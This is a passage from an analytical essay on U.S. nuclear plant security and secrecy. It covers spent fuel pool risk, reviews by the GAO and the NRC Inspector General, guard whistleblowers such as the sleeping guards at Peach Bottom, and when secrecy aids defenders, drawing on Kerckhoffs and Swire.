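Secrecy had also made the research worse, according to the National Research Council. Sandia and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, were separately modelling aircraft crashes into plants. Sandia had results from physical tests that EPRI could have used to check its model, but classification rules kept the two groups from comparing their work. When EPRI finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared the results Safeguards Information, and some of the analysts who had produced them lost access to them. Some of the commission's staff privately told the committee they were frustrated that they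 could not share information they knew the industry could use.

The NRC accepted that sharing information was vital and said it had obtained security clearances for three to five people at each plant site. It blamed much of the difficulty on national rules for classified information, which it could not change. That is a fair explanation for classified results, but not for EPRI's work, which the NRC itself had decided was Safeguards Information.

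### After Fukushima

Most of the spent fuel stayed in pools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, pools held 49,338 tonnes, about 73 percent of the country's total, when 104 reactors were operating. That was somewhat more than the 45,000 tonnes that Alvarez and colleagues had expected for 2010.

During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, officials mistakenly feared that one of the plant's pools had lost its water. The scare led the NRC to reconsider whether licensees should move fuel to casks sooner. Its staff published a study of what a severe earthquake would do to a pool at a reference plant, and then a comparison of costs and benefits. The staff concluded that a fire was so unlikely that faster transfer would not be worth the money. In May 2014 the commissioners accepted this and closed the matter. Macfarlane, by then chairman, cast the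 only vote against.

Congress had asked the Academies for a two-part study of the accident's lessons. The second part, the National Academy of Sciences' *Lessons learned from the Fukushima nuclear accident for improving safety and security*, came out in 2016 and re-evaluated the Academies' earlier conclusions on spent fuel. It noted that the NRC's comparison had not considered sabotage, and recommended a new risk assessment covering both accidents and attacks, for pools and casks. An NRC spokesman responded in *Taking a Look at an Independent Review of Spent Fuel Pool Safety* (2016) that a first look had found nothing that "would require immediate action".

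In 2017 Lyman, von Hippel and the Princeton researcher Michael Schoeppner estimated in *Science* that a severe pool fire could force about 8 million people to move and cause about $2 trillion in damage. The damage figure is more than three times the top of the 1997 range, which the NRC had considered too high. The three objected that the NRC's main calculation had left out terrorism and any damage more than 50 miles from the plant, and had assumed that contaminated land could be cleaned up quickly.

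On 25 February 2026 the NRC discontinued three planned rules on the security of spent fuel, Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported. Two would have covered physical security, accounting for nuclear material and staff fitness for duty at an underground repository. The NRC had proposed one in 2007 and begun planning the other in 2008. The third, planned since 2015, would have allowed applications for more powerful weapons for guards at more kinds of storage sites and on more kinds of shipments.

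The NRC said it dropped the three proposals because its priorities had changed under Executive Order 14300, the 2007 proposal was old, and licensees had shown no interest in the weapons. None of the proposals would have limited how densely licensees may pack a pool, so dropping them did not affect the 2014 decision.

### What secrecy had to do with it

Much of the disagreement was about choices that people could evaluate without a security clearance, such as whether to count damage beyond 50 miles and which attacks to study. Both sides had reasonable positions on which attacks to study. The committee favoured what it called maximum credible scenarios, meaning the worst physically realistic result of each type of attack, even if the attackers would need luck. The NRC preferred scenarios based on past attacks and its judgement of what terrorists might try, because it thought extreme cases could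 mislead people about the real risk.

The size of the radioactive release is a less obvious case. In 2003 the NRC based its tenfold correction on unpublished analysis it was doing for security purposes. But the committee observed that a loss of water leads to much the same events whether an earthquake or an attacker causes it. The NRC's later earthquake study included public estimates of releases, which suggests that the agency could have published more of the physics ten years earlier without describing any attack.

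Assessing how easily attackers could drain a particular pool did require protected information. The NRC had good reason to withhold its studies of pool walls, because the details would help attackers. As a result, outsiders could not check its claim that the walls were far stronger than earlier studies had assumed.

Publishing those studies would not have settled the dispute. The committee had seen much of the secret evidence and still found that nobody could quantify the probability of a terrorist attack on spent fuel, and the NRC agreed. Without that number, the decision to spend several billion dollars on casks depends on how much a country is willing to pay to avoid a disaster of unknown likelihood, which is why Alvarez and colleagues had wanted Congress to choose the figure.

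## Cleared intermediaries in place of public scrutiny

The National Academies committee on spent fuel was a cleared intermediary. Its members saw protected information and reported their conclusions to people who could not see it. Congressional committees, the GAO, the NRC's Inspector General and state officials have done similar work in other disputes over nuclear security. When one of these reviewers concludes that plants are well protected, outsiders cannot check the evidence and have to decide whether to trust the reviewer's judgment.

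### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Who grants access | Who chooses the questions | Who edits the public report | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Congress, by law | Its own members | The committee, though the NRC asks it not to share non-public material | Voters |
| GAO | Congress, by law, though other agencies may hold back their secrets | Members of Congress who request a study | The GAO, after the NRC points out Safeguards Information | Congress |
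| NRC's Inspector General | Congress, by law | The Inspector General | The Inspector General, after NRC managers comment | The president, who makes the appointment, and Congress |
| State officials | The NRC | The NRC, which decides what to send them | Nobody, since they usually advise in private | State voters |

A congressional committee has the strongest right to the evidence, but few legislators could judge a guard force themselves, so the committee asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate.

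The NRC told House members in September 2025 that its Office of the Inspector General had been part of the agency since 1989. The office sets its own programme of audits. For its *FY 2026 Annual Plan* (2026), it asked the commissioners, NRC managers and staff, and members of Congress for suggestions.

Of the cleared intermediaries, state officials can tell the public the least. In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft of the new design basis threat (DBT) to authorities in the affected states, and later gave the commissioners a summary of the comments it received. The officials could not tell residents what they thought of the secret details. But access does not always keep a state from opposing the NRC. New Jersey saw draft threat documents during the later rulemaking, and it also fought the agency in court over Oyster Creek.

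### The GAO's 2003 report on inspections

Representatives John Dingell and Edward Markey asked the GAO to examine how well the NRC oversaw security. For *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO auditors studied the NRC's annual inspections and read the reports on 80 evaluations from the 1991–2001 mock attack programme.

In 2000 and 2001, NRC inspectors recorded 72 "non-cited" security violations and no cited ones. A non-cited violation required no written response from the licensee, and inspectors did not routinely check that the licensee had corrected it. In one of the 72 cases, a guard slept on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC treated this as minor partly because nobody had attacked the plant during that time, and it rated the plant on its website as "meeting security objectives".

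The mock attack reports showed that plants did better when they had prepared. Of 45 evaluations in which the licensee had added guards, training or barriers, 10 (22 percent) included at least one defeat. Of the 35 in which the plant relied on its normal defences, 19 (54 percent) did. The plants that prepared may have been better run anyway, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. The NRC official in charge of the programme also told the auditors that it had left out some of the attackers' capabilities. The official said that plants would otherwise have lost too often and the programme might not have survived, which the public could not have learned from the NRC's published ratings.

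The NRC complained that the draft was neither balanced nor "very useful". In October 2003 its chairman, Diaz, wrote to both representatives and the head of the GAO that the auditors had drawn broad conclusions from "relatively minor, isolated problems". He also pointed out that the industry had hired about 2,000 more guards since September 11. The GAO had already answered that the NRC had suspended both main parts of its oversight, so only the old programme was available to study. Diaz was right that the report revealed little about how well guards could defend plants in 2003, but hiring more guards does not show that the NRC would treat a guard falling asleep as a serious problem.

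### The GAO's 2006 study of the threat

The next study went further into the secret material. Representative Christopher Shays, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, asked the GAO how the NRC had revised the DBT in 2003 and how plants had responded. The GAO worked on the study from November 2004 to January 2006.

The auditors compared successive drafts of the threat and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted on it. They visited four plants, one in each NRC region, with security specialists, and interviewed randomly selected guards there without managers present. They also watched three force-on-force inspections at two sites. The GAO cautioned that four plants could not represent the whole industry and that it had not tested their defences itself.

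The threat staff dropped some weapons after the industry objected, and they also shrank the proposed vehicle bomb. The industry's trade association, NEI, thought the bomb was too large, and the staff reduced it to the size NEI had suggested. NEI objected to the weapons partly because of cost. It said that one would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete and that another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff kept one weapon NEI had objected to, which terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it.

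NRC staff gave reasons for the changes, such as how rarely terrorists had used bombs as large as the one in the draft. Energy Department officials had a similar analysis, which supports the staff's case. The staff also rejected NEI's objection to including a violent insider, so they did not simply do whatever the industry asked. But the GAO thought industry influence was possible because the staff had adopted changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". Without the secret drafts, an outsider could not have known how closely some of the changes matched NEI's requests.

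The GAO recommended that a different NRC office collect comments from industry, so that the threat staff could assess intelligence without hearing what each defence would cost. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but it rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It explained that it had analysed the threat and consulted the industry at the same time only because of the urgency after September 11, and that it had since returned to finishing the analysis first. The GAO answered convincingly that threat assessment never stops, so staff who meet the industry after one revision are already working on the next.

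The auditors also saw that a difficult exercise could lead to better security. At one plant, mock attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though it was unclear whether guards had "killed" them first. The NRC required more equipment and scheduled another inspection. The licensee told the GAO that it spent $37 million on security in the next six months, and the plant passed the new inspection. The GAO did not name the plant, so its neighbours could read the account without knowing that it described their plant.

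### The company on both sides of the mock attacks

In June 2004 NEI hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants, to supply the mock attackers who would test the plants' defenses. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) called this a "blatant conflict of interest". The Energy Department's inspector general had recently found that drills at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant were "tainted and unreliable" because two Wackenhut supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks a day early, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*.

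Wackenhut could have distorted the tests by going easy on its own guards or by pressing harder at plants its competitors protected. In September NEI promised that the manager of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by competitors, and that none would attack their own plant. The NRC cited these promises when it defended the arrangement.

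The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) examined how well the safeguards worked. Investigators thought the safeguards were reasonable but could not guarantee that the two sides of the company stayed apart. The promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. NRC staff had also sent out exercise schedules long before the recipients needed them, and an industry employee on loan to NEI may have told one plant's owner the date of its exercise.

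The investigators also found that the Energy Department had offered in June 2003 to supply the mock attackers, which outsiders had no way of knowing. NRC staff left this offer out of the options paper they sent to the commissioners, and the chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing about it. The Energy Department would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary, but one that guarded no nuclear power plants.

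Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. This is weak evidence. Even if they would have noticed any cheating, three clean exercises cannot rule out, at the 95 percent confidence level, that it happened in as many as 63 percent of exercises. One commissioner argued that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had been worse. That comparison was fair, but the new system still had a conflict of interest.

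The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, as archived in October 2012, still named Wackenhut as the manager of the mock attackers and acknowledged "a perceived conflict of interest". The Inspector General had been independent enough to publish embarrassing facts but had no power to change the contract.

### What makes a reviewer worth believing

A reviewer must be able to criticise the NRC without suffering for it. The GAO has some protection because it works for Congress. The Inspector General depends more on the president, which mattered less when the NRC was independent of the White House. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) reports that by February 2026 President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chairman and required White House review of draft rules. An inspector general who criticises an NRC policy may therefore now be criticising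 the president's policy too.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General still publishes criticism. In June 2026, its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* reported that the programme's guidance lacked clarity. That finding is too mild to show whether the office would publish one that embarrassed the White House.

Reviewers also need full access, or at least permission to disclose what they did not get. The NRC blacked out other agencies' secrets in some of the documents it gave the GAO. When the GAO asked to see some of the blacked-out passages, all but one agency agreed, and the GAO told its readers about the refusal. Future reviewers may have less to examine, because the NRC is halving its security inspection work.

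Access is of little use without technical skill. At one plant, the GAO's team noticed that curtains put up to keep out the sun were blocking guards' view from a bullet-resistant post, and that video equipment was in the way of several gun ports. An auditor checking the security plan might have recorded only that the post existed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) was mostly favourable, but it examined whether inspections were thorough, consistent and in line with NRC standards, so it offers little evidence of whether those standards were demanding enough.

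The freedom to publish disagreement is harder to secure, because the NRC decides which passages of a report criticising it are Safeguards Information. The GAO dealt with this by also writing a classified version and telling readers that the public one was "substantially the same" except for details about the DBT and plant security. The GAO could not honestly have said this if the NRC had made it delete a main finding. It also printed the NRC's letter and its own rebuttal so readers could compare them.

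Finally, a reviewer needs a record of adverse findings. Suppose that before any review, an outsider puts the chance that a plant's security is adequate at 70 percent. The table uses invented numbers to compare a strict reviewer with one who almost never criticises.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving an adequate plant | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of approving an inadequate plant | 20% | 95% |
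| Chance that an approved plant is adequate | 91% | 71% |
| Chance that a criticised plant is adequate | 23% | 32% |

The third row can be worked out from a hypothetical 1,000 plants, of which 700 are adequate. The strict reviewer approves 630 of the adequate plants and 60 of the 300 inadequate ones, so 630 of the 690 approved plants, or 91 percent, are adequate. The lenient reviewer approves 693 adequate plants and 285 inadequate ones, so 693 of the 978 approved plants, or 71 percent, are adequate. The lenient reviewer's approval raises the outsider's confidence only from 70 to 71 percent. Criticism from the lenient reviewer would be alarming because it is so rare.

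Licensees' reports on themselves were almost as lenient as they could be. According to the GAO, none of the 104 plants' quarterly self-assessments identified a security problem from the start of 2001 to the middle of 2003, though licensees had to report only the most serious ones. By contrast, the GAO's harsh 2003 report gave readers a reason to take its praise seriously when it wrote in 2006 that the process for revising the DBT was "generally logical and well defined".

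A reviewer who approves every plant may be lenient, or the plants may all be adequate. The strict reviewer would approve ten in a row only about 2 percent of the time if three plants in ten were inadequate, but 35 percent of the time if all ten were adequate. To judge the reviewer, an outsider needs to know how the reviewer responds to an inadequate plant, and the best evidence is what happened when the reviewer found one.

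### Objections

Critics of the NRC doubt that people who work closely with an industry can remain independent of it. Public Citizen's *Government Auditor's Report Highlights NRC's Failure to Effectively Regulate Nuclear Plant Security* (Hauter, 2003) argued that the NRC had become "captive to the industry". Reviewers could lose their independence too, because they need the agency's cooperation and may soften their criticism to keep it. The risk is greatest for state officials, who see only what the NRC chooses to send them. It is smaller for the GAO, which published two critical studies in three years despite the NRC's protests. Reviewers could also be biased against the industry, and one who condemned every plant would be as uninformative as one who approved them all. The GAO's 2006 study, however, also praised the plants' "substantial" improvements.

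Another objection is that clearances exclude the people most likely to ask awkward questions. The GAO interviewed both NEI and POGO for the 2006 study, but NEI had seen the draft threat and POGO was not among the groups that received it. Reviewers can partly make up for this by asking uncleared critics what to look for and then answering as many of their questions in public as the rules allow. The NRC could also clear some critics, as it did at Catawba, but those critics would then have to keep what they saw secret.

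A published review can still help critics who have no access to the secret information. Brian told Shays's subcommittee that the 2006 study confirmed what had alarmed POGO for three years. Before the study came out, the group could only suspect that industry comments had changed the draft.

A review can also be correct but have little effect. In September 2004 the GAO told Congress that the NRC did not plan to make some of the improvements the GAO had recommended a year earlier, such as checking that licensees had corrected every violation. The NRC adopted others, including more frequent exercises and laser equipment that recorded hits. But a review describes a programme only as it was at the time, and the NRC now plans to stop running the exercises itself after 2028. People who live near a plant will then need a new review by someone who has watched the licensees' own exercises.

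## Whistleblowers, guard surveys and leaks

Guards are at a plant every night and can see problems that cleared reviewers may miss during a visit of a few days. Some of the clearest evidence of weak security came from guards and NRC staff who went to journalists, campaigners or members of Congress, often after their own organisations had dismissed their warnings.

### The dissent that restored the mock attacks

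In the summer of 1998 NRC managers decided to end the mock attacks, which had exposed weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants. David Orrik, who ran them, filed a "differing professional view" in August, the agency's term for a written dissent that a panel reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times, 11 NRC inspection officials filed written objections. Three of them, in the Dallas office, wrote that the decision put "industry profits ahead of public health and safety".

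The managers blamed a shrinking budget and questioned the NRC's legal authority to run the programme. But Orrik's three-man operation cost only $90,000 a year, so the NRC could save very little. The plants could save more, because preparing for one exercise could cost $140,000 to $800,000. Orrik reported that plant security managers had volunteered that they could not justify continued shift training without the prospect of another visit.

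The review panel accepted the dissenters' main point, that following a security plan did not prove a plant could defeat the design basis threat (DBT). Even so, Gillespie and colleagues recommended stopping the mock attacks that tested the plants' defenses until the NRC had resolved the problem. They reasoned that the improvements plants made because of these exercises might amount to new requirements, which the NRC would have to justify separately.

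The exercises stopped at the end of September. The dissenters then leaked their concerns to the press, according to Lyman, and the Los Angeles Times published the story on 3 November. The next day the NRC (1998) called such reports "misleading" because it was still inspecting plant security. But those inspections mostly checked whether plants were following their security plans, so they did not fill the gap the panel had identified.

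On 10 November NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson ordered the staff to resume the exercises immediately, starting with the 11 plants they had never tested. The NRC (1998) attributed the decision to "internal briefings and discussions". Publicity is the more likely reason, since nearly three months of internal dissent had changed nothing and the reversal came a week after the story.

The resumed exercises were also harder, because plants could no longer use more guards than their security plans required. NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), the transcript of a public meeting that May, records Orrik telling the commissioners that the earlier tests had never used the entire DBT. Jackson asked him not to discuss details. His statement showed the public that even the plants that passed had not been tested against the full threat, and it gave attackers little help because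 he had not said which parts the tests left out.

### What guards told outsiders after September 11

Guards from commercial plants began contacting the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) in early 2002, after the group investigated security at nuclear weapons sites. That April, POGO took some of them to brief a dozen congressional offices. In September it published *Nuclear Power Plant Security*, based on interviews with more than 20 guards at 13 plants.

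Guards at only one plant in four told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) they were confident of defeating a terrorist attack. More than half of those interviewed said their plants relied on overtime instead of hiring, with up to six consecutive 12-hour days. Most trained with their weapons once a year for two or three hours, while industry executives claimed 90 hours. At six facilities, guards earned $1 to $4 an hour less than the cleaners. POGO also reported that plants had to prepare for only three attackers and an insider, a number the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept out of its public rule.

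The sample had about two guards per plant, so POGO's verdict on a plant could depend on one or two people. NEI, the industry's trade association, objected that the sample was too small to be representative. The guards had also selected themselves, and guards with complaints are the most likely to call a watchdog group. Badly paid guards also have a reason to describe their conditions as dangerous.

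Brian said in *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*, a 2003 speech to an NRC conference, that POGO had by then interviewed more than 150 guards at more than 30 plants. That answered NEI's objection to the sample's size, but the guards were volunteers, and a larger sample of volunteers can be just as unrepresentative.

The NRC's own records gave better support. Its chairman, Meserve (2003), told Representative Nita Lowey that the regional offices had searched their files after POGO's report and found similar allegations at several plants. Staff also examined eight weeks of guards' actual working hours and used all this evidence to draft the NRC's April 2003 order on working hours. So the NRC already had some of the complaints, but they had not necessarily reached the people in charge. Brian said a private meeting between more than 40 guards and Commissioner Edward McGaffigan showed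 how little the commissioners had heard.

The guards were also right to worry about when they could shoot. An NRC official had told the commissioners in 1999 that states traditionally allowed deadly force to protect people but not property. A guard who fired at an intruder running towards vital equipment could therefore face prosecution.

Entergy, which then owned and ran the Indian Point plant north of New York City, commissioned a study after a guard, Foster Zeh, raised security concerns. A consultant interviewed guards in November and December 2001, and only 19 percent of them said they could adequately defend the plant. Entergy received the report in January 2002 and kept it confidential, but it became public late that year. Senator Hillary Clinton cited it in a letter of 10 December, which is now in the NRC's files.

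According to Brian, 59 percent of the guards described a "chilled environment" between themselves and management, and Entergy put Zeh on administrative leave. The NRC replied that guards were reluctant to raise matters such as labour disputes, but not to raise nuclear safety issues.

Because Entergy paid for the study, it is harder to dismiss as campaigning. But neither Brian nor the NRC says how many guards were interviewed or how the consultant chose them, and the interviews took place only two or three months after the September 11 attacks. Brian called the results "strikingly similar" to POGO's, but Entergy's 19 percent is a share of the guards at one plant, while POGO's one in four is a share of plants.

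NRC inspectors visited Indian Point in December 2002 and January 2003, interviewed about 25 guards and tested equipment. The public summary in the NRC's *Special Inspection of Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* (2003) confirms some of the guards' complaints. Security trainers had used a privately owned laptop for Safeguards Information, and Entergy had no evident programme of routine weapons maintenance. Some training weapons malfunctioned during a test.

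The inspectors found no support for claims that someone had repeatedly got past the intrusion alarms, or that managers had staged exercises so the guards would win. They found no violations, but thought Entergy could have acted sooner when guards first raised some of the problems. The full report is Safeguards Information. Orrik was among the NRC staff who reviewed it, so he still worked at the agency four years after his dissent.

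The guards told the inspectors that their weapons and plans were adequate against the design basis threat (DBT), the attack the plant had to be ready for, though some doubted they could stop a much larger one. This is consistent with the 19 percent figure, because a guard could be confident of defeating the DBT and still doubt that the plant would survive a real attack. Outsiders cannot tell how much a real attack would differ from the DBT.

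Security also improved after the consultant's interviews. Entergy added guards and barriers, and in March 2003 it replaced the contractor, Wackenhut, with its own employees. That July the guards defeated repeated mock attacks in front of observers from the FBI and New York State.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Kerry Beal, a newly hired Wackenhut guard at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, first told a supervisor in February 2007 that colleagues were sleeping on duty, according to POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*. In March a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's inspectors at the plant on behalf of guards who feared retaliation. He wrote that guards napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer and concealed it by waking one another to answer radio checks. He suggested using cameras in the guard towers and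 in the "ready room", where guards wait between duties, and asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General later traced how the agency handled the letter. An NRC engineer noted that investigators had not confirmed earlier complaints about sleeping guards, and doubted that anyone could have seen guards asleep inside the towers. Nobody called the letter's author, who told the Inspector General that he could have given the NRC the names of guards who would confirm his account.

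On 30 April the NRC asked Exelon to investigate. NRC policy was not to send a company complaints about its managers, but two of the letter's three main concerns were about managers. The request left out the trick with the radio checks and the suggestion to monitor the ready room. An NRC security inspection began at Peach Bottom the same day, but nobody asked the inspectors to look for sleeping guards.

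Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team Beal was filming, and never visited the ready room. On 30 May Exelon reported that it could not confirm the concerns. An NRC inspector who reviewed Exelon's report thought that random radio checks were the only feasible way to catch a sleeping guard, although the letter had explained how guards got around them. The NRC closed the case on 22 August.

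Between March and August, Beal filmed ten inattentive guards from one team on four occasions. A reporter from the New York television station WCBS called the NRC about the video on 10 September, and the agency reacted very differently.

| | March letter | September call |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Where and how guards slept, how they avoided detection and how to catch them | Guards were inattentive and a video existed |
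| First review meeting | Two days after the regional office received it | The same day |
| NRC's judgement | No immediate safety issue | Potentially significant safety issue |
| NRC's response | Referred it to Exelon after 34 days | Told Exelon that day; inspectors soon began unannounced checks |

The reporter gave the NRC less information than the letter had, but the main difference was that a television station now had evidence it could broadcast.

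NRC staff saw the video on 20 September and sent a special inspection team. The team found that the ready room was locked, which kept supervisors from making surprise checks, and that a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. Exelon dismissed Wackenhut from the plant four days later, the Associated Press reported. The violation carried a $65,000 fine, which was small for a company of Exelon's size. The NRC (2008) told two senators that it had issued a bulletin to gather information from the industry.

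NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) expressed doubt that a closer look at Exelon's answer would have revealed that guards were sleeping. NRC managers had some evidence for this, because guards from the team denied knowing about the sleeping even after the video came out. Those denials are a good reason not to rely on interviews, but they don't justify ignoring the letter, whose author had warned that guards would keep quiet when questioned and had proposed cameras instead. An inspector who walked to the ready room would have found the door locked and the view blocked.

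In the Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008), NRC chairman Dale Klein said, "The NRC missed it and the plant missed it."

Beal lost his job because of the tapes, according to The Patriot-News' *Tape lit fuse for nuclear changes* (2008). In December 2007 his lawyers had asked the NRC to investigate how Exelon handled his reports and the retaliation he said followed.

### What an employee may lawfully disclose

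Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act prohibits nuclear licensees and their contractors from punishing employees for reporting suspected violations to the employer or the NRC, for refusing to take part in violations, or for testifying to Congress. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer can win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Employees who succeed can get their jobs back and recover lost pay.

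The NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 1-2001-015* (2002) describes a complaint from an Indian Point guard who said that Wackenhut had fired him in June 2000 partly for objecting to excessive overtime. A guard in this position may go months without pay while waiting for a ruling, so even strong legal protection may not persuade colleagues to speak up.

Section 211 limits what an employer can do to a guard, but a guard who publishes Safeguards Information (SGI) still risks a fine or prosecution, even if the plant is badly defended. A guard may find it hard to tell what is protected. "Guards on my shift fall asleep" is a general complaint, but "the guard in the north tower sleeps from three to four" describes an uncorrected weakness that an attacker could use.

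The NRC is the safest recipient for such details, because its security inspectors are authorized to know them and usually need to. The congressional committees that oversee the NRC are also entitled to SGI, but it is less clear that a guard may legally send a protected drawing to a congressional office that has not asked for it. A guard is safer describing the problem in general terms and letting a committee demand the details.

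An insider can help Congress ask better questions without going to the press. Someone who attended security meetings between the industry and the NRC in October 2002 gave notes to Representative Edward Markey, who used them to question the agency. The NRC (2003) replied the following March.

Section 211 does not mention journalists, so a guard who goes to the press is less clearly protected than one who goes to the NRC. NRC employees also take a risk when they send out restricted documents, as the Inspector General's investigation of the Oconee letter showed.

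NRC staff can still dissent internally, but the procedure is changing. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) listed an overhaul of the agency's Differing Views Program among recent changes made under Executive Order 14300, but did not describe the new procedure. It matters whether someone more independent will have a say, because in 1998 NRC officials judged a dissent against a decision by NRC managers. There may also be fewer security staff left to use the procedure, since Lyman reported in September 2026 that the NRC was eliminating the office it had created after September 11 to handle security.

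### What a leak can establish

Beal's film proved that guards at Peach Bottom slept on duty, which Exelon and the NRC had failed to confirm. It did not show how common this was at other plants, or even on other teams at the same plant. People leak footage only when it shows a problem, so counting leaks is a bad way to estimate how many plants have one.

A lack of leaks is also weak evidence of good security. Guards may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, as they did at Peach Bottom. NRC employees may keep quiet too. Brian cited an Inspector General's finding that 47 percent of them did not think it was safe to speak up at the agency.

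Guards know about their own hours, training and weapons, and investigators confirmed their complaints about these most often. They are less able to judge whether an attack would cause a meltdown, which also depends on the plant's equipment and operators. Their accounts are therefore most useful when they prompt a check by someone with access, as POGO's interviews did with working hours.

None of the accounts of these four cases mentions an attack that used the leaked information. This is only weak evidence that the leaks were harmless, because attacks on American reactors are so rare that there would probably have been none even if the leaks had been useful to terrorists. The content of the leaks is better evidence. An attacker could not learn where to go or what to bring from a national failure rate, a survey result or a list of working hours.

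Some disclosures were riskier because they identified a particular weakness at a named plant, which could help an attacker for as long as the weakness remained. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1998 that NRC inspectors had climbed the fences at six of the ten places they tried at the Vermont Yankee plant. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, POGO pointed out that terrorists could get weapons that would penetrate the kind of guard posts used at Indian Point.

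Beal's film also named a plant, but the NRC had two weeks' warning before CBS broadcast it nationally on 24 September 2007. By then inspectors were making unannounced checks at Peach Bottom day and night.

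## When secrecy helps the defender and when it hurts

Kerry Beal's film showed potential attackers a weakness at Peach Bottom and also forced Exelon to deal with it. Many disclosures about security have both effects. Writers on codes, computers and terrorism have tried to work out when one outweighs the other, and the answer differs for a cipher, a patrol route and a concrete wall.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

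In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. According to the translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the second is that the system should "not demand secrecy" and should cause no inconvenience if it falls into enemy hands. Designers who follow this requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, assume that the enemy already knows the method, though they don't have to publish it.

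Users instead keep the key secret, which is the particular word or number they have agreed on. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents could change the key whenever they liked. If a spy steals it, they can choose another that evening and lose only the messages sent under the old one. Replacing a stolen method could mean new equipment and training for a whole army. Part of the reason for the principle, then, is that a key is easier to replace than a method.

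A nuclear plant's licensee can change passwords, duress codes and patrol times in a day if they leak, but it cannot move a pump or thicken a wall if a drawing of them leaks. The lasting damage from such a leak is a good reason to protect the drawing. The licensee also has reason not to rely on the drawing staying secret, because a plant runs for decades and many workers and contractors will see where the pump is.

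### Swire's model

Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers assume that secrecy saves lives. In a draft paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tried to explain how both could be right by comparing a high wall with a pit covered in leaves. The wall works even though attackers can see it, but the pit works only against people who don't know it is there.

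How long the pit stays useful depends on how often attackers come, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they tell one another. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort, see what works and post the answer online. An army that attacks a fortress risks heavy losses each time, and the soldiers who discover the trap may die before they can tell anyone about it. Defenders can also move the pits at random between attacks, which makes what the attackers have learned out of date.

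Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, called a defence "unique" to the extent that each attack on it resembles a first attack. Secrecy works well when uniqueness is high. The article also sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The nuclear examples in the table are not Swire's.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
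|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a plant's location | Open source: the result of an old test, after repairs |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: tonight's patrol route | Information sharing: the design basis threat (DBT) |

A patrol route is the easiest case to judge, because attackers could use it and residents have almost no need to know it. Someone watching from a nearby hill might learn a fixed route in a week, but the licensee can change it the same evening.

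It is harder to say whether keeping a wall's thickness secret helps the defender. Attackers cannot test a plant's wall again and again, so without drawings they have to guess how much explosive to bring. But if the wall can withstand any charge they could carry, knowing its thickness would not help them and might deter them. Secrecy helps most when the wall is too thin, which is also the kind of wall outside engineers would most want to examine.

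The design basis threat (DBT) is useful to both attackers and defenders. Because all power reactors share it, raising the number of attackers it assumes after a leak could mean hiring more guards across the country. But outsiders who knew that number could also use it to argue that the standard is too low. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous*, cite GAO testimony and a newspaper article from which readers could have inferred the number, and say that both helped push the NRC into stronger action. Defenders usually share such information among themselves, as the NRC does with its cleared stakeholders.

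The result of an old security test, without the details, should be public once the licensee has corrected the weakness, because neighbours and legislators can use it to ask for better security. A minute-by-minute account of the test is more like a patrol route, which is kept secret because it could help an attacker.

Swire doubted that openness would often improve physical defences, because flaws in a wall are easier to find than flaws in millions of lines of code, attacks are rare, and the military has its own experts. But mock attacks exposed weaknesses at 27 nuclear plants in the 1990s, and Exelon's own investigators failed to find the sleeping guards. Mock attackers test a plant much as friendly hackers test software, but very few people see what they find.

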